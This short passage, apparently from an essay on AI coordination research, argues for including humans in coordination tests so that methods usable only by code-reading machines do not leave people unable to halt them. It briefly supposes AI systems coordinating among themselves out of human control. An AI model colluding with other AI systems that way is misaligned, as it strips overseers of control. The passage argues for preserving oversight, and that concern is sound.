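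Researchers who work on coordination can reduce the danger by including people as participants in their tests from the start. If a method works only for machines that can read one another's code, it gives those machines an advantage over everyone else. The group is more likely to stay under human control if the method also works for people, who are slower and have no code to show, and lets them call a halt.
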